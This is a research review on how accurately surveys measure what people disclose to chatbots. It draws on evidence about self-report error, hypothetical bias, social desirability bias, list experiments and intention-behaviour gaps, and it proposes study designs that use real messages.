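Asking whether someone has ever done something might seem safer, since they need to remember only one occasion to answer "yes" correctly. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They studied people who take part in paid online research through Prolific and asked how many had used AI to help complete a study.

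Of 504 participants asked the question directly, 11.3% said yes. A list experiment with another 1,996 participants, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, gave an estimate of 14.2%. The researchers also matched the message times in 408 people's ChatGPT histories to the times when those people were completing studies. In this group, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help at least once.

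The 68.4% comes from different people, so subtracting 11.3% from it does not give the share who misreported. Everyone in the group of 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, while only about 63% of the survey participants did. If weekly users in the survey resembled the 408, and nobody else in the survey had ever used AI on a study, the true figure for the whole survey would be 0.63 × 0.684, or about 43%. That is still around three times the list experiment's estimate, but it assumes that the 408 were typical weekly users. They may not be, because they had all agreed to share first their chat histories and later their records of completed studies, and many people invited at each stage did not.

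The two measurements also count slightly different things. A participant who asked ChatGPT what a word meant, or whose study had told them to use it, might not think of this as getting help from AI. Labelling errors could also inflate the 68.4%, because one wrongly labelled submission is enough to count a person as having used AI. The classifier and a human coder agreed on 88 of 100 submissions, and many participants had dozens of submissions to label. The 68.4% can also miss people who used AI, because 76.5% of the 408 also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have.

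Forgetting is still a likely part of the explanation. The 408 people had completed 712,930 eligible submissions, an average of about 1,750 each, and ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of them. Someone who pasted in one awkward question two years earlier, and had completed a thousand studies since, could honestly answer "no". The list experiment would not correct this, because it helps people who remember but would rather not say, not people who have forgotten. The difference between 11.3% and 14.2% was also too small to be clear evidence that people were hiding anything.

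Several of the surveys discussed here, including those by Zufferey and colleagues and Malki and colleagues, recruited through Prolific, and a participant could ask a chatbot to answer for them. The answer would then be a language model's description of what a sensible user discloses. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. But at the 1% rate, a survey of 100 people would contain about one assisted response, although a small survey could easily contain none or several, because the most active 5% of the 408 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Either way, AI-written answers are probably a much smaller problem for surveys of disclosure than honest participants who don't remember.

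### The same problem with phones and social media

There is far more research on whether people know how much they use their phones. Parry and colleagues combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use, mostly of phones and social media, covering about 52,000 participants. The average correlation was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-reports therefore accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences between people in logged use. The correlation did not clearly vary with the type of question or the medium.

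Group averages were not reliable either. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23. An evaluator can't correct a survey figure for disclosure by raising or lowering it by a standard amount, because the wider research doesn't establish whether people tend to report too much or too little.

Whether people overestimate or underestimate their habits may depend on what they are asked to estimate. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated their number of visits. Parry and colleagues saw a similar pattern of over-reported time and under-reported counts, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Telling a chatbot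 one's age is a brief event, like a site visit, so people may under-report how often they do it. Nobody appears to have tested this on chatbot disclosures.

Self-reports do better when people only have to choose a broad category. In *Wired to be connected?* (2019), a small study that included logged app use, people who said they spent 10 to 20 minutes a day on Facebook averaged 24 minutes in the logs, and those who said more than an hour averaged 110. The categories ranked the groups correctly but were much less informative about individuals. Logged use among the 16 people who chose 10 to 20 minutes ranged from about 5 to 66 minutes.

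Asking about a recent, well-defined period may also help. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025) compared two kinds of self-report from 495 adolescents with tracking data from their phones. Their reports about the past year averaged 1.44 hours of social media use, while the tracking app recorded an average of 1.64. When they reported again after the tracking, the average was 1.63. The first comparison is imperfect because the adolescents may have used their phones differently earlier in the year. An average can also be correct despite large individual errors, if those errors cancel out. To estimate a disclosure rate, though, the evaluator needs the average across people.

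### Which disclosure questions to ask

People can probably say whether they have ever told a chatbot about a major event, such as a cancer diagnosis. A "no" to that question is more reliable than a "no" to whether they have ever mentioned their age. People can also report what they deliberately held back and why, and they are the only source for details they deleted before sending a message. A survey can reasonably ask them to sort facts into those they share freely and those they almost never share.

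People are poor at remembering how often they disclose routine facts, and worse at remembering how often they disclose particular facts together. To say how often they mention both their card debt and their irregular income, a user would have to remember what each message contained. They would need the same detailed memory to say whether they gave a fact in their first message or only after the chatbot asked for it. Few people could reproduce the wording of something they typed last month, and a user who wrote "had a decent month for once" may not realize that they disclosed an unstable income.

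Researchers can get more accurate answers by asking people about one conversation instead of how often they disclose something. For example, they could ask people with card debt to recall the last time they consulted a chatbot about money and say whether they mentioned the debt. The share who say yes is an estimate of the disclosure rate. The question also excludes people who have never asked a chatbot about money, who would have had to answer "never" on the scale used by Zufferey and colleagues. However, participants may recall their last memorable conversation instead of their most recent one, and they may forget details they mentioned in passing, such as a child's age.

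## Answering about an imagined conversation

Asking people about their last chatbot conversation on a subject excludes anyone who has never had one. Kempermann and colleagues avoided this by asking people which facts they would include in a prompt, but participants then had to imagine the conversation. People often choose differently in an imagined situation than in one with real consequences. Economists call this difference hypothetical bias and have mostly measured it in choices involving money.

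### What people say they would pay

Economists use surveys to ask what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as an unpolluted coastline. Crane (2018), in *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, a news release from Ohio State University, traces the interest in hypothetical bias to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on cleaning up the oil and protecting wildlife in Alaska. If people would actually pay less than they said, a claim based on their answers would be too high.

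To measure the bias, researchers can ask one group what they would pay for something and sell the same thing to another group for real money. They then divide one average by the other:

ratio = average amount people say they would pay / average amount people pay

If people say they would pay an average of $12 for a desk lamp, and similar people who have to hand over the money pay an average of $8, the ratio is 12 / 8, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio below 1 means people pay more than they say.

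List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. The size of the bias depended on how researchers asked for a price, whether people were buying or selling, and whether the item was a private good, like a lamp, or a public one, like a park.

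A few extreme results explain part of this. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, rechecked the data and found that two ratios above 25 came from a single study of selling, which had used different methods to get the hypothetical and real prices. Without those two ratios, the difference between buying and selling was no longer statistically significant, although the bias was still larger for public goods.

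In the published version of the same paper, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) kept only studies of buyers that asked for hypothetical and real prices in the same way. This left 28 studies with 83 ratios. The median ratio was only 1.35, so in the typical comparison people overstated by about a third. The ten highest ratios, which averaged 10.3, pulled the mean up to 2.60, not far from List and Gallet's figure. The other 73 averaged 1.54.

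The bias also grew with the sums. Murphy and colleagues' model predicts almost no bias when people say they would pay $10, and a ratio of 2 when they say $32.50. People who chose between options showed less bias than people who named a price. Students showed more bias than other adults, but all the students were studied in laboratories, so the setting could explain the difference.

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used far more data, from 131 studies. According to Crane, people in these studies said they would spend almost twice what they actually spent. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt) found a smaller average bias for consumer goods alone, 21%, or a ratio of about 1.2.

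These analyses also disagree about what affects the ratio. In their main models, Murphy and colleagues found a smaller bias in studies that compared the same people's stated and real payments, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger bias in such studies. Murphy and colleagues warned that their results were sensitive to the choice of model, and would remain so until economists had a comprehensive theory of why the bias occurs. Without such a theory, it is hard to predict the bias for a new kind of choice, such as whether to tell a chatbot about a debt.

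### Remedies that work for prices

Economists have tried several ways to bring stated payments closer to real ones. One is "cheap talk", telling respondents about the bias before they answer and asking them to avoid it. Another is a certainty follow-up, which asks people who say they would pay to rate how sure they are. The researcher might then count only the confident answers as a yes. Researchers can also make a survey consequential by giving respondents reason to believe their answers will affect something they care about, such as whether a city builds a park.

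In Penn and Hu's 2018 analysis, all of these remedies reduced the bias. Crane reports reductions of 41% for cheap talk, 99% for certainty follow-ups and 95% for consequential surveys. Suppose people say they would pay $20 for something but actually pay $10. Cheap talk would cut the $10 difference to $5.90, certainty follow-ups to 10 cents and consequential surveys to 50 cents.

Results in individual studies vary much more than these averages suggest. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of the remedies, lists one food experiment in which cheap talk reduced the bias without removing it, and an experiment with apples that had mixed results. In a study about expanding a recreation site, there was no hypothetical bias to correct, and cheap talk and certainty questions pushed the stated values below the real ones. This fits with *Cheap talk efficacy under potential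 and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), which found that cheap talk works better when the bias is larger.

Penn and Hu (2023) found in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* that certainty follow-ups can also correct too much. The choice of cut-off can cause this. Suppose 50 out of 100 people say they would buy the lamp, and 30 of those 50 rate their certainty at eight out of ten or higher. Counting only those 30 gives the right answer if 30 people would actually buy it, but an answer that is too low if 40 would. Researchers can find out how many would buy it by running a real sale. But to choose a cut-off for disclosure, they would need to know what people actually tell a chatbot, which is what the survey was supposed to estimate.

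### Why the ratios don't carry over to disclosure

A survey about prices mainly leaves out the need to hand over money, so it makes sense that people tend to overstate what they would pay. A survey about disclosure leaves out several things, which could bias the answers in different directions.

In a real conversation, the driver has a reason to mention the card debt, because the advice may be better for it. A questionnaire gives no advice, so some people may say they would withhold a debt that they would actually mention. The effort of typing, however, can make people disclose less than they said they would. Ticking "debt", "income" and "savings" takes three clicks, while explaining them on a phone takes a few sentences that a tired person might not bother to write. A list of facts also reminds participants of things they might not have thought to mention.

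Urgency could make people disclose more or less. A driver with a card payment due tomorrow might describe the whole household budget, or might type "cant make my card payment what do i do" and leave out their irregular income. Someone filling in a questionnaire without that pressure has to guess which they would do.

Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that people may worry about privacy more when a survey asks what they would share than when they are writing a prompt. In *Now that you mention it*, Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017) showed that reminding people about privacy can affect what they reveal. They gave participants one of three newspaper extracts and then asked for personal information. One extract described Facebook making money from users' data, another described Dropbox and Microsoft adopting a standard to protect user data, and the third described the health benefits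 of wearable technology.

People who had read either privacy extract, even the reassuring one, were less likely to give their name and email address than people who had read the extract on wearable technology. In one analysis, the reassuring extract lowered the share who gave their first name by about 14 percentage points and the share who gave their email address by about 13. All participants had read at the start that the study was about online privacy, so the effect might have been larger if the comparison group had had no reminder of privacy.

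However, Marreiros and colleagues found that thinking about privacy had no clear effect on answers to 13 other questions, including ones about age, health, income and debts, and 84% of participants answered all of them. These topics are much closer to the context factors in an evaluation prompt than names or email addresses are, so thinking about privacy may matter less for the driver's debt than for details that could identify the driver. It did reduce answers to a set of more intrusive questions, on subjects such as sexual partners, so it could still affect the most sensitive topics.

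Because these influences work in opposite directions, an evaluator can't use the ratios from price research to correct a disclosure survey. Even for prices, a standard correction is risky. A panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suggested dividing hypothetical values by two. But 70% of the ratios collected by Murphy and colleagues were below two, so halving would have made most of those stated values lower than the real ones.

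Halving doesn't give a consistent answer for disclosure. Suppose 60% of people with card debt say they would mention it and 40% say they would leave it out. Halving the first figure gives a disclosure rate of 30%, but halving the second gives an omission rate of 20%, and so a disclosure rate of 80%. Price research can't show whether surveys overstate or understate disclosure, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure.

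It is also unclear whether buying or selling prices are the better comparison. Users give up privacy in return for advice, which is more like selling than buying. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, found that most studies of selling showed no hypothetical bias, or less than studies of buying usually do. In their field experiment with containers of honey, hypothetical and real selling prices did not differ significantly. This might suggest that the bias in disclosure surveys is small, but the comparison is loose because someone selling honey knows what they will get for it, while the driver can't know in advance how much mentioning the debt will improve the advice.

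### Imagined and actual privacy choices

Experiments on privacy provide closer evidence, because they compare what people say they would reveal with what they do reveal. In *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti (2018) tested whether the same influences affect hypothetical and actual choices. The "privacy paradox" is the apparent mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do.

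*The paradox of wanting privacy but behaving as if it didn't matter* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants completed two surveys in a row. In the first, the researchers told some people that their answers would be linked to their email address, stored without encryption and shared with outsiders. They told others that their answers would be unlinked, encrypted and kept private. In the second survey, everyone had the same intermediate protection, with answers unlinked but unencrypted. Protection therefore improved for the first group and worsened for the second.

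Differences between the groups in the first survey show how people respond to the protection itself. Everyone in the second survey has the same protection, so differences there show how people respond when it seems better or worse than before. Adjerid and colleagues found that real choices depended less than hypothetical ones on the actual level of protection, and more on how it compared with what came before.

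This kind of error can occur even when the average is right. A survey might correctly predict that half of people with card debt will mention it, yet mislead an evaluator about what makes them more or less likely to do so. For example, the driver might sincerely say they would discuss money only with a chatbot that deletes its records, but then use whichever one is already open on their phone.

The finding about protection has held up better than the finding about comparisons. *Objective versus Relative Risk in Privacy Decision Making* (Hermes, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiments with students in Germany. Both the level of protection and the comparison affected hypothetical choices, but neither affected actual ones. Hermes and colleagues suggest that their students cared more about privacy than the original American participants, and may have been unwilling to show their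 true preferences in the real setting. In both countries, better protection affected hypothetical choices more than actual ones, so survey answers about which privacy features would encourage disclosure deserve particular caution.

Hypothetical answers may be more reliable for ranking facts. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, Tan, Sharif and colleagues (2018) asked 434 people to set prices for selling seven personal details to six kinds of organisation. Some participants believed a market for this data was already operating and could earn them money, and the researchers had them sign in with their Google accounts to make this convincing. Others knew they were only helping to evaluate a planned market, or just imagined one.

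The average order of the seven details was the same in every version. Gender was the least valuable, followed by age, relationship status, occupation, email address, home address and phone number. This gives some support to using a survey to rank facts, as Kempermann and colleagues did. But phone numbers and gender differ greatly in sensitivity, and participants did not have to consider which details would help someone advise them. People might be willing to share their occupation but still leave it out of most questions about diet.

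Tan and colleagues also found that prices were not generally higher in the hypothetical versions, but this result is less certain than the one about order. Only 114 people completed the realistic versions, and the margin of error was so wide that prices could have been more than 50% higher in the most hypothetical version. Of the 190 people assigned to a realistic version, 76 (40%) dropped out, compared with about 9% in the hypothetical versions. The two groups who remained reported similar concern about privacy, but in pilot data the people who dropped out had been more likely to refuse to sell their details.

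### Having people send a real message

Two of the remedies from price research are hard to use for disclosure because they require knowing the direction of the error. A cheap-talk script has to tell people which mistake to avoid. A script saying that people often overstate how much they would share would probably lower the stated disclosure rate, even if that rate was already too low. Counting an unsure "yes" as a "no" also lowers the rate. Certainty ratings are still worth collecting because they show how much a result depends on people who were mostly guessing.

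Researchers could make the answer consequential, without an assumption about direction, by recruiting people who currently want advice about a problem and having them write a full message in an ordinary chat window. Participants would send it to a live model and could continue the conversation after the reply. The driver would then have a real reason to mention the card debt, and would also have to make the effort to type it. Some of the urgency would return too if the driver needed to solve the problem that week.

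Participants should see a list of facts only after the conversation, so the list can't remind them what to include. They could then mark which facts are true of them and which they think were relevant, so researchers can calculate a disclosure rate.

The same design could measure hypothetical bias in disclosure directly. Researchers would randomly assign participants either to answer a questionnaire about the message they would write or to write and send one. Separate groups matter because people who have just said they would mention a debt may then mention it to be consistent. If 70% of people with card debt in the questionnaire group said they would mention it, and 50% of those in the message group did, the questionnaire would have overstated disclosure by 20 percentage points. With 200 indebted people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points. If 40%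 of recruits had card debt, researchers would need about 500 people per group to reach that number.

A third group could write a full message without sending it. Comparing this group with the questionnaire group would show the combined effect of removing the list and having participants type, and comparing it with the group that sent messages would show the effect of getting a reply. If the unsent messages contained mostly the same facts as the sent ones, researchers could collect realistic prompts without running a live model or risking harmful advice to a participant in serious financial or medical difficulty.

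There is evidence for some parts of this design. Economists have tested consequential surveys and certainty ratings on payments, and Tan and colleagues tested a realistic setting for selling personal data. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, people exchanged messages with live models, but doctors had invented the cases they wrote about. Using participants' own problems, and comparing their messages with questionnaire answers from a similar group, is a proposal based on that work. The remedies worked for prices, but this doesn't show how well they would work for disclosure.

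Dropouts could be a serious problem for such a study, since the most private people may leave when they learn that they have to send a real message. Suppose 100 people with card debt start, 40 leave, and 36 of the remaining 60 mention the debt, a disclosure rate of 60%. The rate for all 100 would be 36% if none of the 40 would have mentioned it, and 76% if all of them would have. Researchers could check what kind of people left by asking about debts and attitudes to privacy at recruitment, mixing in unrelated questions to avoid drawing attention to the study's topic.

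## Answers chosen to look sensible

People who remember their past messages well and can imagine the next one accurately may still not report what they think. Suppose researchers use a questionnaire to ask the delivery driver whether they would tell a chatbot about their card debt. The driver thinks "yes, probably", then worries that this sounds careless with private information, and ticks "no". This is an example of social desirability bias, the error that arises when respondents give the answer that makes them look better.

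### Editing an answer before giving it

To answer a survey question, a person has to understand it, search their memory, form an answer and decide what to report. Forgetting interferes with the memory search, while social desirability bias mostly affects the last step, when the respondent edits an answer they already have. Asking the driver about one recent conversation may therefore help them remember it without making them more willing to talk about it.

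People may edit their answers to manage what others think of them, or they may deceive themselves. Someone who likes to think of themselves as private could sincerely report that they never discuss money with a chatbot. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) allow for this by counting the respondent as a possible audience for the answer. An anonymous form helps people who worry about what a researcher will think, but people who have deceived themselves will give the same wrong answer on any form.

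Researchers can measure the bias most directly by checking answers against records. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates for potentially sensitive information and compared their answers with the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. Graduates who used the web form reported more of the sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated system fell in between.

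Kempermann and colleagues recruited participants from an online platform to rank context factors. The participants had no interviewer to impress, which probably made their answers more honest than they would have been in a telephone survey. They may still have cared what the researchers would think, or wanted to feel sensible.

### How large the bias usually is

Most sensitive topics have no records to check answers against. Blair and colleagues instead collected 264 comparisons between direct questions and list experiments, on topics such as vote buying, prejudice and drug use. They treated the difference in each comparison as an estimate of the bias.

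In the 196 comparisons where researchers expected people to hide something, direct answers were 3.5 percentage points too low on average, according to the paper's *Errata*. In the 68 where researchers expected exaggeration, direct answers were 12 points too high on average. However, 21 of these were about support for authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer can bring punishment as well as embarrassment. Questions about racial and religious prejudice showed no clear bias, which surprised Blair and colleagues. They conclude that the bias is typically below 10 points, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out smaller biases on most topics. List experiments also miss self-deception, because people who have misled themselves will miscount in the same way.

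A small average bias can also hide a lot of false answers. When people conceal something, the size of the bias is:

bias = true rate × share of those people who deny it

Blair and colleagues cite earlier research in which 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. If 5% of a population uses a drug and half of them deny it, a survey will underestimate drug use by only 2.5 percentage points. Among people with a debt, mentioning it to a chatbot could be much more common than that. If 60% of them mention it and a quarter of those deny having done so, the survey's estimate will be 15 points too low.

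Blair and colleagues argue that this kind of bias arises only if respondents have an audience in mind, believe that the audience can at least guess their answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect some negative consequence for giving a different one. In an anonymous survey about chatbots, any such consequence would probably be slight, and it is unclear which answer the audience would prefer.

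### Careful or competent

People who want to look sensible in a disclosure survey may understate or overstate what they would disclose. A driver who would mention the card debt might deny it to seem careful about giving private details to a technology company. Another driver, who would type only the bare question, might claim they would mention the debt because people who are good at asking for advice tell the adviser everything relevant.

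The direction of the error depends on which of these the respondent has in mind. In a study of surveys about racial attitudes, *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007) treats a clear belief about which answer is desirable as a necessary condition for the bias, along with a strong wish for approval and a lack of privacy. If respondents disagree about which answer is desirable, their errors will partly cancel out:

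stated rate = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Here *p* is the share of people who would mention the fact, *h* is the share of those people who say they would not, and *c* is the share of the others who falsely say they would. Take 100 people with card debt, of whom 50 would mention it, and let both *h* and *c* be 20%. Ten people wrongly say they would not mention the debt and ten wrongly say they would, so the survey gives the correct rate of 50% even though 20 answers are wrong. With the same *h* and *c*, the survey gives 68% if 80 of the 100 would mention the debt, and 32% if only 20 would. These errors therefore make common disclosures look rarer than they are and rare ones look more common.

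The subject of a survey may affect which answer seems more sensible. Zufferey and colleagues asked about sharing personal data, which probably makes caution look good, and about six in ten ordinary users said they never shared details of their wealth. Kempermann and colleagues asked about seeking advice, which makes thoroughness look good, and users ranked income first in all four financial themes. This contrast is what one would expect if the framing changed the answers, but it doesn't prove that it did, because the two surveys had different participants and a ranking gives people no way to say that they would leave everything out.

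### Another reason the rankings may have matched

Kempermann and colleagues took the close match between the users' and professionals' top-five lists to mean that users are likely to include nearly everything professionals consider relevant. But participants may have answered with what a sensible person would include, rather than what they would include themselves. They would then have been doing the same task as the professionals, with less expertise. The lists could therefore match even if users' real messages contained hardly any of these facts.

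The few differences between the lists offer a weak clue. Across the eight themes, the users' top fives contained seven entries that the professionals' lacked: age three times, and occupation and gender twice each. In three of the four financial themes, these entries displaced family situation, sometimes along with another factor. People often mention their age, gender and occupation when they introduce themselves, so users may have been reporting a real habit. They may equally have assumed that any adviser would want to know these details.

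A researcher could start to separate the explanations by asking another group of ordinary users which factors an adviser would need. If their ranking differed clearly from the disclosure ranking, the original participants were probably not just judging relevance. If the rankings matched, both explanations would remain possible, because people may actually disclose whatever they think is relevant.

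An experiment with real messages would be more informative. The researcher would tell half the participants that careful users keep personal details out of their questions, and the other half that good questions include plenty of background. In each half, some people would rank the factors, and others who currently need advice would write to a chatbot. If the instructions changed the rankings but not the messages, the rankings would partly reflect what seemed sensible to say. If both changed in the same way, the instructions would have affected what people disclose as well as what they say they would disclose. The experiment should include some facts that are relevant but embarrassing, such as gambling losses, because participants would then have to admit something unflattering to look competent.

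### Asking about other people

People may be more honest about a behaviour when the question is about someone else. For *Underreporting of AI Use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas reports that students' most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for other people was four to five days.

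The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* explains that the two figures should be about equal on average, because every respondent belongs to the same population as their peers. Ling and colleagues described the gap to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked what could explain it. These students largely pointed to shame, saying for example that admitting to AI use could make someone seem lazy or unable to do the work. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause of the gap, and Imas thinks the true figure is closer to 90%.

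The 19 computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) also overwhelmingly reported hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some closed tabs or dimmed their screens. But eight were comfortable telling close friends, or being open when others were already using AI openly. Hiding something from an instructor is therefore poor evidence that a student would hide it in an anonymous survey.

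The gap could also arise because students overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report compares this with research on alcohol and drugs, in which students often think their peers drink more or use more drugs than they do. One student suggested that only a small share of students rely on AI for coursework, but that some assume most do because AI use is easy to notice on campus. The 98 students could only offer opinions about other people's motives, and Ling and colleagues had no records of actual use, so the survey can't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from each cause.

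The wording may also explain some of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% were students who believed the average student on campus uses AI. If 60% of students used it and everybody knew this, 100% of them could truthfully say that the average student does, creating a 40-point gap without anyone lying or misjudging their peers. The answers about days per week avoid this problem, but students could still have overestimated how often others use AI.

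*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) instead asked students at a liberal arts college to estimate the percentage of their peers who regularly used AI for schoolwork. The average estimate was 64.5%, and groups that used AI more gave higher estimates, so students may have been judging from their own use or their friends'. In a spring 2026 survey by Henricksen and Gallagher, 84% of students said directly that they used generative AI at least weekly. Those students were probably at another university, so the difference from 60% could reflect heavier use, less shame, or both.

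Asking about other people would work less well for disclosure. Students can see ChatGPT open on a classmate's laptop, but hardly anyone sees what other people tell a chatbot about their debts. Respondents would have to guess, probably from their own habits or from what they think a sensible person would do.

### Hiding one answer in a count

A list experiment keeps the question about the respondent's own behaviour but hides the answer. For example, a researcher might randomly divide 1,000 people into two equal groups. One group sees three ordinary statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same three plus "I have told a chatbot about my debts". If the average counts are 1.12 and 1.34, the estimate is:

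1.34 − 1.12 = 0.22, or 22%

Someone who reports a count of four has admitted to all the statements, whereas a count of two doesn't reveal which two are true. Researchers therefore choose ordinary statements that are unlikely all to be true of one person. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others.

The 22% is a share of all participants, including those with no debts. If 55% of participants have debts and have asked a chatbot about money, then 40% of that group (22 / 55) have mentioned their debts at least once. The disclosure rate for a single message could be much lower.

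The main disadvantage of a list experiment is lost precision. Only half the participants see the statement about debts, and their answers to the ordinary statements add random variation. Blair and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the estimate when the two groups are equal in size:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) + 4*V* + 4*C*] / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of participants, *p* is the true share for the sensitive statement, *V* is the variance of the count of ordinary statements, and *C* is the covariance between that count and the sensitive statement. In the studies they collected, *V* averaged 0.75 and *C* averaged 0.025. With 1,000 people and a true share of 22%, the two methods compare as follows:

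| | Direct question, answered honestly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.17 / 999 = 0.00017 | 3.27 / 999 = 0.0033 |
| Standard error | 1.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 95% margin of error | ±2.6 points | ±11 points |

The variance of a list experiment is about 19 times that of a direct question, so it would need around 19,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 1,000. In this example, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Giving everyone two lists, with the debt statement on only one of them, would roughly halve the variance and reduce the margin of error to about 8 points.

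A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when some people lie. According to the *Errata*, with 1,000 participants, a list experiment can be expected to be more accurate only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 5.6 percentage points. This threshold assumes a true share of 50%, but changes little at other values.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates. When asked directly, 9.6% of students admitted cheating with ChatGPT, while the list experiment estimated that 23.7% had. The margin of error on that 14-point difference was also about 14 points, so the evidence that students were hiding cheating is fairly weak. The gap was only about three points in the list experiment by Sehgal and colleagues on using AI to complete paid studies.

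Nguyen and Goto found no such gap for intentions. When asked directly, 22.5% of students said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in future, and the list estimate was 21.6%. People may find it easier to admit to a plan than to something they have done, which would make surveys about what users would tell a chatbot more trustworthy. But the margin of error was again about 14 points, so substantial bias in either direction is still possible. The estimates for smaller groups were even less reliable. The estimated share who had cheated was about 33% among women in their later years of study, 43 points higher than among newer female students, which implies an impossible share of about −10% for the newer group.

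The format can also cause problems. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this bias, warns that common remedies sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. For example, someone who had never thought of their debts as a secret might start to after seeing how carefully the researcher hides their answer.

The greatest limitation of list experiments for building prompts is that they give rates only for groups. An evaluator also needs to know which facts the same person would disclose together, and this can't be worked out from the rates for single facts. A researcher could add a statement about having mentioned both debts and income, but the 14 factors used by Kempermann and colleagues form 91 pairs, and each pair would need its own group. At 500 people per group, the study would need 45,500 people plus a comparison group, and each estimate would have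 a margin of error of about 11 points. The results would still not show which three or four facts people mention together.

A direct questionnaire records all of a person's answers, so it shows which facts they say they would combine. An evaluator could use the questionnaire to build the prompts and run a list experiment only on a fact that people are especially likely to conceal or exaggerate, such as a debt. With 1,000 people, this check would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias exceeded about 16 points. Even if it detected a bias, it could not identify which participants had changed their answers, so the evaluator would not know which combinations to correct.

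## From intending to disclose to typing the message

Suppose the delivery driver remembers past conversations well, imagines the next one accurately and has no wish to impress anyone. They say in a survey that they would tell a chatbot about their card debt, and they mean it. A week later they type "should i put 500 in stocks". An evaluation prompt based on the survey answer would include the debt, but the real message doesn't mention it. Psychologists call it the intention–behaviour gap when people sincerely intend to do something but don't do it, and have often studied it in exercise, diet and medical screening.

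### How well intentions predict actions

Sheeran, in *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002), combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.53, which psychologists conventionally call large. Squaring that figure shows that intentions accounted for about 28% of the differences in behaviour between people. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, report a lower correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies, which accounts for about 18% of the differences.

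Counting people makes the larger figure easier to picture. Take 100 people with card debt, of whom 50 intend to mention it and 50 actually do. A correlation of about 0.53 would look like this:

| | Mention the debt | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to mention it | 38 | 12 |
| Don't intend to mention it | 12 | 38 |

Intentions correctly predict what 76 of the 100 people do, compared with 50 for a coin toss. But a prompt usually contains several facts. If errors about different facts were independent, the survey would be right about all three facts in a three-fact prompt for only 44% of people (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76).

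The correlation also doesn't guarantee that the survey gets the average right. It could be just as high if only 30 of the 100 people mentioned the debt, and the survey would then overstate the disclosure rate by 20 percentage points.

Sheeran and Webb (2016) explain in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that most of the gap comes from "inclined abstainers", people who intend to act but don't. In the table, these are the 12 people who meant to mention the debt but left it out. For most behaviours psychologists have studied, this group is larger than the group who act without intending to.

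Webb and Sheeran, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), combined 47 experimental tests in which researchers had randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but went further in their behaviour than about 64% of it. If the treatments had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

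Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions. According to Conner and Norman, another 15 experiments hardly changed intentions but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so the treatments probably also worked in other ways, such as by making people more confident. This matters when users' intentions change. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, six participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they meant to disclose less. An evaluator who removed facts from prompts to match such plans would probably remove too many.

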